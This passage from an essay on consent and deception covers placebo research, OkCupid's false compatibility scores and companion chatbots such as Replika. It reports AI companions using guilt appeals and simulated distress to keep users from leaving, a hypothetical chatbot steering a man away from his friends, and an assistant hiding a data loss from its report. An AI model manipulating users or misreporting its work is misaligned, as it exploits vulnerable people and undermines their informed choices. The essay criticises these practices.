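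Miguel's consent would be invalid if the doctor knew of a further risk, had reason to think it would matter to him, and kept it from him. He would know just as much if nobody had discovered the risk, but Millum and Bromwich think the cases differ because a doctor who conceals the risk uses her knowledge to control his decision. They accept that a doctor may also have a duty to help a confused patient decide well, but they treat that duty as separate from whether his consent is valid.

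The requirements also vary with the stakes. The Encyclopedia notes that sellers don't usually have to disclose everything relevant or check that buyers understand it. A seller can hold a buyer to a signed contract, whereas a patient can normally stop an invasive treatment at any point.

### Which false beliefs defeat consent

In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), Dougherty argues that deception makes consent invalid whenever it conceals a deal-breaker, meaning a fact that would have made the person refuse. If someone lets you dye her hair chestnut brown and you secretly use pink, you don't have her permission, because she agreed only to brown. Dougherty thinks the same is true of sex. He argues that lying about one's job or romantic intentions to get someone into bed is a serious wrong if the truth would have been a deal-breaker, because the other person hasn't validly consented. Many people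 regard such lies as a minor wrong.

His explanation is that people give up only the rights they intend to give up. If a man who hates Chihuahuas lends his key to a neighbour who falsely says her dog is a Great Dane, he hasn't agreed to have her Chihuahua in his flat. It doesn't matter whether his dislike is reasonable, because it's his flat.

Critics have tried to limit this conclusion. According to *Sexual Deception* (2023), which defends a restricted version of Dougherty's view, Green revived an old legal distinction in 2020, arguing that only deception about the nature of the act itself invalidates consent. On Green's account, lies about the surrounding facts may still be wrong for other reasons. Dougherty had already questioned distinctions of this kind because people differ about which facts are central, so that a partner's religion, for example, may be decisive for one person and irrelevant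 to another.

In *Consent and deception*, Jubb (2017) objects that Dougherty's view applies far beyond sex, even though deception often helps people get along. If a host invites a man to dinner only because he claimed to love her terrible novel, Dougherty's view seems to imply that he is in her house without valid permission. In *Not What I Agreed To*, Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021) suggest that the deceived person's consent is valid but may not cover what happened. Conventions about meaning help determine what it covers. Consent to sex with a condom doesn't cover sex after a partner secretly removes it, but a white lie needn't change what someone has agreed to.

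Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, accept Dougherty's conclusion about lies but reject his explanation. They use his example of Courtney, who lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither of them knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. On Dougherty's account, her consent is invalid even though nobody deceived her, but Candace is excused because she couldn't reasonably have known. Bromwich and Millum reply that two strangers about to have sex can be fairly sure that some unknown fact would put one of them off. If such facts made consent invalid, the strangers would have to question each other at length first.

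Bromwich and Millum propose instead that a lie defeats consent when the liar uses it to control the decision by hiding something she has reason to think would be decisive. Candace knows no more about the skis than Courtney does, so she can't control Courtney's decision by hiding their history. The philosopher Neil Manson thinks that deception comes in degrees, and that only lies about strong deal-breakers defeat consent. Bromwich and Millum answer that a woman whose lover lied about being married wouldn't feel better if she heard that she wouldn't have minded had her life been slightly different.

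The two accounts can give different answers about a misinformed user. Suppose Nadia, still unaware of her eleven missing orders, lets the assistant delete the old files. On Dougherty's account, her permission is invalid whatever caused the loss, because she would have refused had she known. On Bromwich and Millum's account, it is invalid if the assistant logged the loss but hid it from her in its report, and valid if a fault that nobody could have detected caused the loss. They designed their account for people, so applying it to software probably means asking what the company behind the assistant knew or should have known.

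### Consenting to a falsehood without knowing what it is

Research on the placebo effect, in which people improve after a treatment with no active ingredient, often depends on deception. A patient's expectations can affect how much pain she feels, and researchers may need to change those expectations while keeping the treatment the same. One method, called the balanced placebo design, combines two things the participant might hear with two things she might receive:

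| | Participant hears that it's the drug | Participant hears that it's a placebo |
|---|---|---|
| She receives the drug | True | False |
| She receives a placebo | False | True |

This separates the drug's effect from the effect of believing in it, but the researchers have to lie to half the groups. In an ordinary double-blind trial, researchers withhold information without lying. They tell participants that they will get either the drug or a placebo, and neither side knows which until later.

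*Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) describes an asthma study in which researchers gave patients salt water to inhale and told them it would open or narrow their airways. The researchers didn't mention placebos beforehand and explained the deception only afterwards, yet they reported that every patient had given informed consent. Miller and colleagues think that explaining the deception later can reduce the harm but can't cancel the wrong, just as compensation for negligence doesn't undo the violation of someone's rights.

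Their solution is authorised deception. Before people decide whether to take part, the researchers tell them in the consent form that they have "intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study". The researchers also state that an independent ethics committee has confirmed that the form accurately describes the major risks and benefits, and that they will explain the deception at the end. The committee must also have decided that the deception is necessary and that the research is valuable enough to justify it.

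Miller and colleagues concede that this isn't fully informed consent, but Millum and Bromwich's account helps explain why it can still be valid. The volunteer doesn't know which statement is false, but she knows that she is giving up her claim to an accurate description of some parts of the study for a limited time, and that no major risk is being hidden. Similarly, someone can agree to a surprise holiday without knowing the destination, as long as she knows how long she'll be away and what sort of trip to expect.

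The case is harder when a volunteer would have refused because of the particular lie. Suppose Tomas joins a study of a new painkilling cream only because his mother has chronic pain, and the cream turns out to be moisturiser. The form warned him that part of the description was false, but he didn't imagine the cream contained no painkiller. On Dougherty's account, his consent holds only if he was willing to be misled even about that. On Bromwich and Millum's, it matters whether the researchers had reason to think he joined because of the painkiller. If he had told them about his mother, they should have turned him away instead of relying on the general warning.

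Authorised deception also fits badly with an existing relationship of trust. In another study that Miller and colleagues discuss, researchers deceived women with irritable bowel syndrome about pain treatments, and the women's usual clinic doctor carried out the procedures. Patients rely on their own doctors to tell them the truth, so Miller and colleagues would have someone else do the research. The Encyclopedia raises the related case of a patient who asks her doctor beforehand to lie if her prognosis is hopeless. Her request gives the doctor some permission to lie, but he may be unwilling to do so, and she may later face decisions that depend on the truth.

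### Whether a warning spoils the placebo effect

Researchers have worried that warned volunteers would become suspicious and ruin the results. Martin and Katz (2010), in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, tested this on 40 people, most of them students. They told everyone they were comparing a new anaesthetic cream with ordinary moisturiser, though both creams were the same moisturiser. Half of the consent forms included the warning that Miller and colleagues had proposed, and the forms were otherwise identical.

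The researchers applied heat to each person's arm to find the temperatures they rated at 3 and 6 out of 10 for pain. During training, the researchers secretly used the milder heat with the fake anaesthetic and the stronger heat with the control cream. They then tested both creams at the stronger heat. With the fake anaesthetic, people rated the pain 1.05 points lower if they had received the warning and 1.40 points lower if they hadn't. The difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance.

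So the placebo effect clearly survived the warning, but the study was too small to rule out that the warning weakened it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the warning could have removed as much as 1.6 points of relief or added as much as 0.9. The warning didn't put anyone off taking part, and 90% of those who read it said it made them curious. About the same number of people in each group wondered whether the anaesthetic was real. Martin and Katz caution that patients may react differently, since they have more at stake than healthy students testing a cream.

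Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010), in *Placebos without Deception*, tried giving patients placebos without lying to them. They recruited 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome and randomly assigned 37 to take placebos for three weeks and 43 to have no treatment. They labelled the bottles "placebo pills". Before the assignment, a doctor or nurse spent about fifteen minutes telling each patient that placebo effects are powerful and that the body can respond to pills automatically, as Pavlov's dogs did to a bell. The doctor or nurse also said that a positive attitude would help but wasn't necessary, and that patients had to take the pills faithfully.

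| After three weeks | Openly labelled placebo | No treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Overall improvement (4 = no change, 7 = substantially improved) | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Patients reporting adequate relief | 59% | 35% |
| Fall in symptom severity (on a 500-point scale) | 92 | 46 |

Most patients seem to have understood what they were taking. When the researchers asked what was in the pills, 22 of the 29 who answered wrote "nothing" or named a harmless substance such as sugar or flour. But the patients rated their own symptoms and knew whether they were getting pills, so some may have reported improvement because they thought they should. They had also answered advertisements for a "mind-body" study, which probably attracted people who were open to that kind of treatment. Because nobody received a placebo disguised as medicine, the trial can't show whether deceiving patients would have helped them more.

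If doctors can get most of the benefit honestly, they have little reason to ask patients to authorise a lie. But staff can label a placebo honestly and still make misleading claims about it. The trial's staff told patients that rigorous tests had shown placebos to produce "significant mind-body self-healing processes", which is a very confident description of the evidence. Justman (2013), in *Deceit and transparency in Placebo Research*, criticises placebo researchers for using clever ambiguities as well as outright lies. A participant who agrees to one clearly described deception hasn't thereby agreed to be misled by other statements on the consent form.

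### OkCupid's false match scores

The dating site OkCupid gave pairs of users a percentage meant to show how compatible they were. It based this score on both users' answers to questions on subjects such as God, guns and horror films (WNYC Studios, *#32*). In July 2014, OkCupid's co-founder Christian Rudder revealed that the company had deliberately shown some people false scores. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, Rudder (2014) explained that the scores predicted successful conversations, but the company wondered whether they did so only because people believed them.

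To find out, OkCupid told pairs who were a 30% match that they were a 90% match. As expected, they sent more first messages. They were also more likely to exchange four messages, which the company counted as a real conversation. OkCupid then told some good matches that they were bad ones. The pairs most likely to reach four messages were good matches who were told the truth. When a pair had only a good match or only a high score, Rudder concluded, "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth".

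Four messages are weak evidence that two people like each other, though. One reader, Jennifer, commented that she had sat through dull dates with supposed 90% matches because she trusted the score and hoped things would improve. The false score may have persuaded people to keep trying without making them happier with the result. As with Nadia's thumbs-up, the company was measuring behaviour that depended on a belief it had created.

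Rudder's main defence was that new websites have no blueprint, so companies must experiment to find out what works. He also argued that everyone does it and that "if you use the Internet, you're the subject of hundreds of experiments". Fortune (2014) compared the episode with the recent outcry over a Facebook study of users' emotions. Another reader of Rudder's post, Brandon, accepted that websites test different designs, but said that this time OkCupid was "just lying to people". He thought the harm was slight but recommended that an independent group review such experiments in future.

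Rudder also said that the company told users their correct scores afterwards. In Zwillich and Rudder's interview *It's Not OK Cupid*, the journalist Todd Zwillich asked about people who might have missed a good partner because of a false low score. Rudder answered that every user who sent a message during the test was later notified. But Zwillich was asking about people whom a low score had discouraged from sending one.

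### Why accepting the terms of service isn't enough

Rudder appealed to common practice and didn't claim that users had agreed to false scores. But another company might say that its users agreed to tests when they accepted its terms of service. Even if they had read every word, accepting those terms would fall well short of authorised deception.

A clause about testing doesn't tell users that the company may lie to them. On Millum and Bromwich's account, people must share an understanding of what they are agreeing to, but users could reasonably take the clause to cover the colour of a button or the order of profiles. Miller and colleagues discuss a drug study whose consent form warned that some of the information "may be inaccurate". They consider even that an understatement, because the researchers knew that they would deceive some participants.

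The other safeguards are usually missing too. No independent committee checks whether the test is necessary or how it might harm people, and the terms don't specify when the deception will end. The match score was also OkCupid's main tool for helping people choose whom to write to, so a false one misled them about the decision they wanted help with. The site could have asked for volunteers, explaining that some of their scores would be wrong for the next month and that it would then correct all of them, including those of people who had never exchanged a message. If very few had agreed, that would have suggested that users didn't want to be deceived. Miller and colleagues make the same point about patients who decline to join a deceptive study.

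Even if websites do work this way, as Rudder claims, that doesn't mean the users consented. Dougherty rejects the idea that people consent to a deception if they have good reason to expect it. How common a wrong is doesn't affect whether its victims have agreed to it. A driver who expects a garage to overcharge him, for example, hasn't given it permission to.

### Agreement before, during and after

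People can agree to what a system tells them at different times, and what their agreement justifies depends on what they know when they agree. Suppose Marta, a trainee pharmacist, uses a program that puts deliberate errors into practice cases to teach her to spot them. Marta learns this from the program before she starts, and it corrects every error at the end of the session.

Marta has given **advance agreement to a process**, so the program may state a false dose in a practice case even though she doesn't know which dose will be wrong. Her agreement doesn't cover a false answer when she asks about her mother's tablets. Advance agreement can make a deception permissible only within the limits the person understood, and preferably while she can still change her mind. Marta knows she has an agreement she can end, unlike someone who enters the experience machine and forgets having chosen it.

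If she asks about her mother's tablets, gets a wrong answer and thanks the program, her thanks are an **acceptance of an output while misinformed**. Like Leila's thumbs-up, they depend on a false belief and don't show that she agreed to be misled. At most, her acceptance might help to excuse the company for acting on it, if it had no reason to suspect a mistake.

Even then, the company should correct the mistake once it finds out. Millum and Bromwich discuss a woman who thinks her neighbour is asking for her lawn mower when he is asking for her lawn blower. She says yes, and he does nothing wrong by taking the blower. But if he had been asking to keep it, she would have good reason to want it back once they discovered the misunderstanding. Similarly, a company that learns it gave Marta the wrong dose can't use her thanks as a reason not to tell her.

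Now suppose Marta discovers that the program has also been adding errors to its answers outside the practice cases, as a surprise test. She is annoyed at first, but then decides that the test has made her more careful and is glad it happened. This is **approval after learning the truth**. She can forgive the company, drop any complaint and agree to more surprise tests, but none of this means that she had agreed to the earlier ones. Bromwich and Millum argue that if someone else controlled a person's decision, her later change of mind about it doesn't make the decision any less controlled.

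Later approval can still be good evidence of what someone would have wanted if informed, and can help a company decide what to offer next. It's a weaker reason to deceive other people without asking them. The Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical in which patients refuse treatments that a language model reliably predicts they would be glad to have had. Most people think doctors should respect the refusal anyway, at least when the patient is a competent adult. If predicted gratitude can't override a refusal, it's hard to see how it could replace asking when there is time to ask.

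### When the influence produces the approval

Another difficulty is that people may approve of an influence because of what it did to them. Martin and Katz's study offers some evidence of this. After the researchers revealed that the anaesthetic was fake, 13 of the 20 people who had received the warning clearly preferred having had it. Of the 20 who hadn't, only three would rather have been warned. The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups probably didn't start out with such different views about deception. Most people seem to have come to endorse whatever had happened to them, or at least not to mind it.

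The wording of the questions may have contributed, since the researchers asked one group whether they would rather have been warned and the other whether they would rather not have been. Martin and Katz also suggest that people may have hidden their annoyance because the experimenter who had just deceived them asked the questions. More than a third of the warned group said they would have been angry or disappointed without the warning, but nobody in the other group reported feeling that way. Perhaps the warned group overestimated how much they would have minded. If so, the deception upset people less than we might expect, but that doesn't mean they agreed to it.

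Dismissing every approval that an influence helped to produce would be too strict. Suppose two badly matched OkCupid users started talking because of a false 90% score, married, and later learned about the experiment. They wouldn't be married without the false score, so it affects how they feel about the experiment. But they can judge their marriage from experience, so their gratitude is good evidence that the score worked out well for them.

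A person's approval of an influence is weaker evidence that it was acceptable if the influence changed the standards they use to judge it. Suppose a chatbot spends a year persuading a man that his friends give worse advice than it does. When the company tells him it designed the chatbot to do this, he says he's glad, because the chatbot was right about his friends. He knows what the company did, but he is relying on the chatbot's view of his friends to decide whether it was acceptable. What he said before that year would be better evidence, as would the views of people who had never used the chatbot.

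Asking people beforehand can give a less favourable result. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* describes interviews with potential participants about several ways of using deception in a trial, including one in which people would learn of it only afterwards. Most didn't think deception was always wrong, but they reached no consensus on whether any of the proposals was acceptable. An antidepressant trial is much more serious than a test of moisturiser, which may explain some of the contrast with Martin and Katz's students. The interviewees also hadn't been deceived in the trial, so they had no such experience that they might want to excuse.

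## Companion chatbots: users who know they are talking to a machine

People who use companion chatbots know from the start that they are talking to software. Companies build these chatbots to act as friends, partners or confidants, with names, personalities and some memory of earlier conversations. Character.AI has about 28 million active users and Replika about 2.5 million. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

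Suppose Graham, a widower, talks every evening to a companion chatbot he has named Elsie. He knows Elsie is a machine, but when it writes that it missed him, he doesn't know whether it felt anything. He hasn't thought about how the company makes money from their conversations, and he assumes Elsie will be much the same tomorrow.

Most companion apps earn more when people use them more, and some are built to make leaving hard. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit that found five apps using emotional manipulation when users tried to say goodbye. One chatbot wrote "I exist solely for you, remember?", and another described grabbing the user's wrist. Such replies increased engagement when the auditors tested them on members of the public. De Freitas suggests that the replies work by making users feel responsible for the chatbot, so that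 leaving seems like abandoning someone in need.

### Replika's update in February 2023

Replika's users found out suddenly how much the company could change their chatbots. It sold subscriptions for $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, and subscribers could exchange sexual messages with their chatbots. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority cited reports that minors could reach sexual content, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and gave it 20 days to comply. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide, without alerting users. Chatbots that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

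*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts written in January and February on Reddit's Replika forums.

| Posts on Replika forums | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |
| Posts with signs of mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

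The software that classified the posts made mistakes. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had labelled as sad, and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing their Replika altogether. The posts came from 3,784 people, so they can't show how common distress was among the millions who used the app. Some of the distress was clearly serious, and the forum's moderators put up links to suicide hotlines.

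*AI Gossip* (2025) quotes one user as writing "It's hurting like hell", and reports that users felt betrayed by their Replikas as well as by the company. Although the app and accounts still worked, some users concluded that the companion was no longer the same entity, according to earlier research reviewed in *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026). Their reaction seems to have been closer to grief than to a customer's anger at losing a paid feature. In a separate survey, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn the permanent loss of various things. On a 100-point scale, they rated their Replika at 64, a pet at 75 and a favourite brand at 47. The researchers recruited them through Replika's own online communities, with help from its chief executive, so the respondents were probably more devoted than most users.

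General-purpose chatbots can provoke similar reactions. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studies the backlash when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

A satisfied Replika user in January 2023 would presumably have rated the app highly. That user knew that Replika was software, but may have been badly wrong about how long the relationship would last and who controlled it.

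### Whether the comfort rests on a delusion

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robots could not meet older people's need for company. They thought people want others to care about them, not merely to believe that others do. A robot can make people believe it cares but cannot actually care, so anyone who takes comfort in its affection is deluded. On this view, Graham feels satisfied by his evenings with Elsie while one of his deepest desires goes unfulfilled, as the deceived businessman did in his marriage.

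The philosopher John Danaher replied to worries of this kind in 2020 by distinguishing three sorts of robot deception:

- **External state deception** misleads someone about the world, as when Elsie tells Graham that his daughter hasn't written and she has.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has a feeling or ability it lacks. Elsie's message that it missed him may be an example.
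- **Hidden state deception** conceals something the robot really can do or is doing, as when it turns its head away but keeps filming.

Danaher thinks superficial state deception is mostly harmless and may not be deception at all. We judge whether other people care about us from how they behave, so if a robot consistently behaves as a caring person would, he sees no reason to demand more of it. He considers hidden state deception much more serious, because it can amount to betrayal.

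This helps explain why a chatbot that says it had a nice afternoon seems less objectionable than one that secretly passes on what Graham tells it. But behaviour is weaker evidence of feeling in a language model than in a person, because a model has learned from human writing how people express affection and could produce the right words whether or not it felt anything. "I exist solely for you" is hard to place on Danaher's list because the chatbot is both claiming a devotion it may not have and hiding that the reply keeps people in the app.

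The Replika update raises a difficulty for both views. If caring requires only consistent behaviour, the users were right that their companions had stopped caring about them in February. If the companions had never cared, the users lost no real affection, but they lost something they had organised their evenings around. Neither view excuses the company for giving no warning.

### Users as partners in the illusion

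More recently, *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) gives users a larger part in the deception. It uses media scholar Simone Natale's idea of "banal deception", which is built into how ordinary technology works. Users contribute to it, in Natale's words, when they "actively exploit their own capacity to fall into deception". A chatbot shows typing dots and uses sympathetic phrases, and users imagine the rest from a lifetime of talking to people. Narwane and colleagues concede that calling users complicit may sound harsh, but they hope that people who notice their part in the illusion can take back some control.

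This describes Graham better than the word "delusion" does. He chose Elsie's name, and he tells it about his day because he enjoys the exchange more when he treats it as a real conversation. However, taking part in the illusion doesn't make him responsible for all of it, or mean that he has agreed to let the chatbot make it hard for him to leave.

It's unclear whether people like Graham believe that their companions care about them, pretend to believe it, or do something in between. They could be like readers who cry over a character in a novel while knowing she doesn't exist, though readers don't usually complain that the character has lost interest in them. One user in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) seemed to treat a companion as another mind, telling it, "It feels like you're no longer as invested in our relationship." Another was painfully aware of talking to a machine and told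 it, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI."

The same person can hold both attitudes. Someone standing on a glass floor high above the street may know that it is safe and still be unable to relax. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls this kind of automatic response an "alief", to distinguish it from a belief. Graham may know that Elsie is a program and still feel guilty about closing the app. If so, reminding him won't help much, because he already knows.

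### What the experiments found

There is fairly good evidence that companion chatbots can briefly relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes in different ways and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| How people spent 15 minutes | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
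|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot, knowing it was AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The groups were small, partly because about half of the people recruited failed a comprehension check. But people didn't need to think the chatbot was human for it to help. This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that the comfort depends on a delusion, since people who knew they were talking to an AI could still have believed that it cared. In a larger experiment, a warm companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, compared with 2.1 for an unemotional assistant running on the same model. People also felt far more "heard" by the companion.

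When De Freitas and colleagues extended the test to a week, loneliness fell by about six points on average after each conversation, but the relief didn't build up. Loneliness also declined over the week among people who only filled in the daily survey. One participant wrote that it felt amazing to have "someone (or something...I guess?) listen".

Longer trials have found less benefit. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. By the end, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with other people, but they scored no better on a separate 18-item scale of social health. They may have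 noticed a benefit that the scale didn't detect, or the chatbot may have given them a pleasant but mistaken impression of their social lives.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by researchers at OpenAI and MIT. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly varied whether people typed or spoke and what they talked about. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started, though average dependence was low. Participants chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show that extra use caused these problems. A bad week, for example, might make someone both lonelier and more inclined to chat. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

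Kirk and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of companionship. They adjusted the internal workings of one model to vary how "relationship-seeking" it was, meaning how much it expressed emotion, claimed to have lived experience and showed an interest in the user. Each of their 2,028 participants talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

People rated the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the colder ones, by 11 points out of 100 in the first session but only four by the twentieth. People who used the relationship-seeking versions became more attached and more interested in having an AI companion in future, but were no better off in emotional or social health. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and the researchers estimate that relationship-seeking AI produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people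 who used it. This is at most an early sign of dependence, since a month of short chats is limited exposure. But the results show that ratings from first conversations, which developers often use in training, overstate how much people will keep liking this behaviour.

Newer studies have mixed results. De Freitas describes a 2026 trial in which a wellness-oriented companion improved students' well-being over six weeks, compared with students who didn't get the app. In another 2026 study, texting daily with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen person, though the human pairs had first met briefly face to face. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. That study wasn't an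 experiment, and nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't return, so it's weaker evidence of harm than the finding alone suggests.

A conversation with Elsie, then, will probably make someone like Graham feel less lonely that evening, but there is much less reason to think that a year of such evenings will reduce his loneliness overall.

### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025 and in effect since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots directly. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), requires a clear notice that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The company behind Elsie may therefore not have to give Graham this notice, because people who install an app sold as an AI companion are unlikely to think it is human.

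The law gives more protection to users the company knows are minors. The company must tell them that they are talking to AI. By default, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

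New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, covers adults too. At the start of an interaction, companies must tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, though they need not do so more than once a day. If the interaction continues, they must repeat the notice every three hours.

California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. The law is named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT, and it could set a national standard (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). Companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections designed for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The governor signed the law with other bills to protect children online, and the measures include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting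 chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

Reminders every three hours will reach only the heaviest users. Even the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, although the researchers had asked for only five minutes. People who talk for hours may need a reminder most, but someone can become attached through short daily conversations, as many of Kirk and colleagues' participants did.

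None of these trials tested the reminders that the laws require, but they give some reason to doubt that reminders would change much. Kirk and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to AI. After a month, those with the relationship-seeking versions still scored 11 points higher out of 100 than those with the colder versions on how conscious AI seemed to them, and five points higher on whether they believed it really is conscious. Similarly, the warning banners that researchers tried on sycophantic chatbots changed people's opinion of the chatbot but didn't protect their judgement. A reminder could even hurt someone who is already sad about having only an AI to talk to.

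### What Graham would have to know

Graham agreed to talk to a machine, and his agreement carries some weight. Nobody tricked him into using the app, he can close it at any time, and he has no duty to spend his evenings more usefully.

For his continued use to count as informed, he needs to understand not only that Elsie is software, but also that its expressions of affection aren't good evidence that it feels any. He needs to understand that the company may have designed its replies to keep him talking, that the company can change Elsie or shut it down, and that the relief he feels after a conversation may not make his life less lonely. He doesn't need to know how a language model works, just as a patient doesn't need to know the chemistry of a drug. On Millum and Bromwich's account of consent, he needn't have taken in all of these facts, but the company mustn't hide any that it has reason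 to think would change his mind. Its use of guilt appeals is an obvious candidate, since they work best on people who don't recognise them as a technique.

SB 243's notices cover only the first of these facts, the one he already knows. A longer notice would help, but the app might contradict it. Replika has advertised that it makes people feel heard "because it genuinely cares about you". If a company puts a disclaimer on its sign-up page and then has the chatbot profess its love every evening, it can't fairly blame users for responding to the chatbot. Gabriel and colleagues' standard, that relationships with assistants shouldn't rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement", applies to the conversations as much as to the disclaimers.

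Timing also matters, because Graham agreed before he was attached to Elsie, and any approval he gives later will partly reflect that attachment. Before he pays for a lifetime subscription, and again before any major update, the company should tell him that Elsie may change, so that he can use the information.

Replika's company had 20 days to satisfy the Italian regulator, so it could probably have given users some warning. It could also have let them return to the old version sooner where the law allowed. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that made their companion cold. Those who could return to the old version rated their expected mourning at 39 out of 100, compared with 51 for those who couldn't. The option to return reduced the expected loss but didn't remove it, since people whose companion hadn't changed gave ratings of 16 or below.

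Other problems call for design changes. De Freitas recommends keeping the features that comfort people, such as warmth and constant availability, and removing guilt appeals and simulated distress when users try to leave. If Graham would like Elsie to beg him to stay, the company could offer that as a setting, explain what it does and leave it off until he asks for it.
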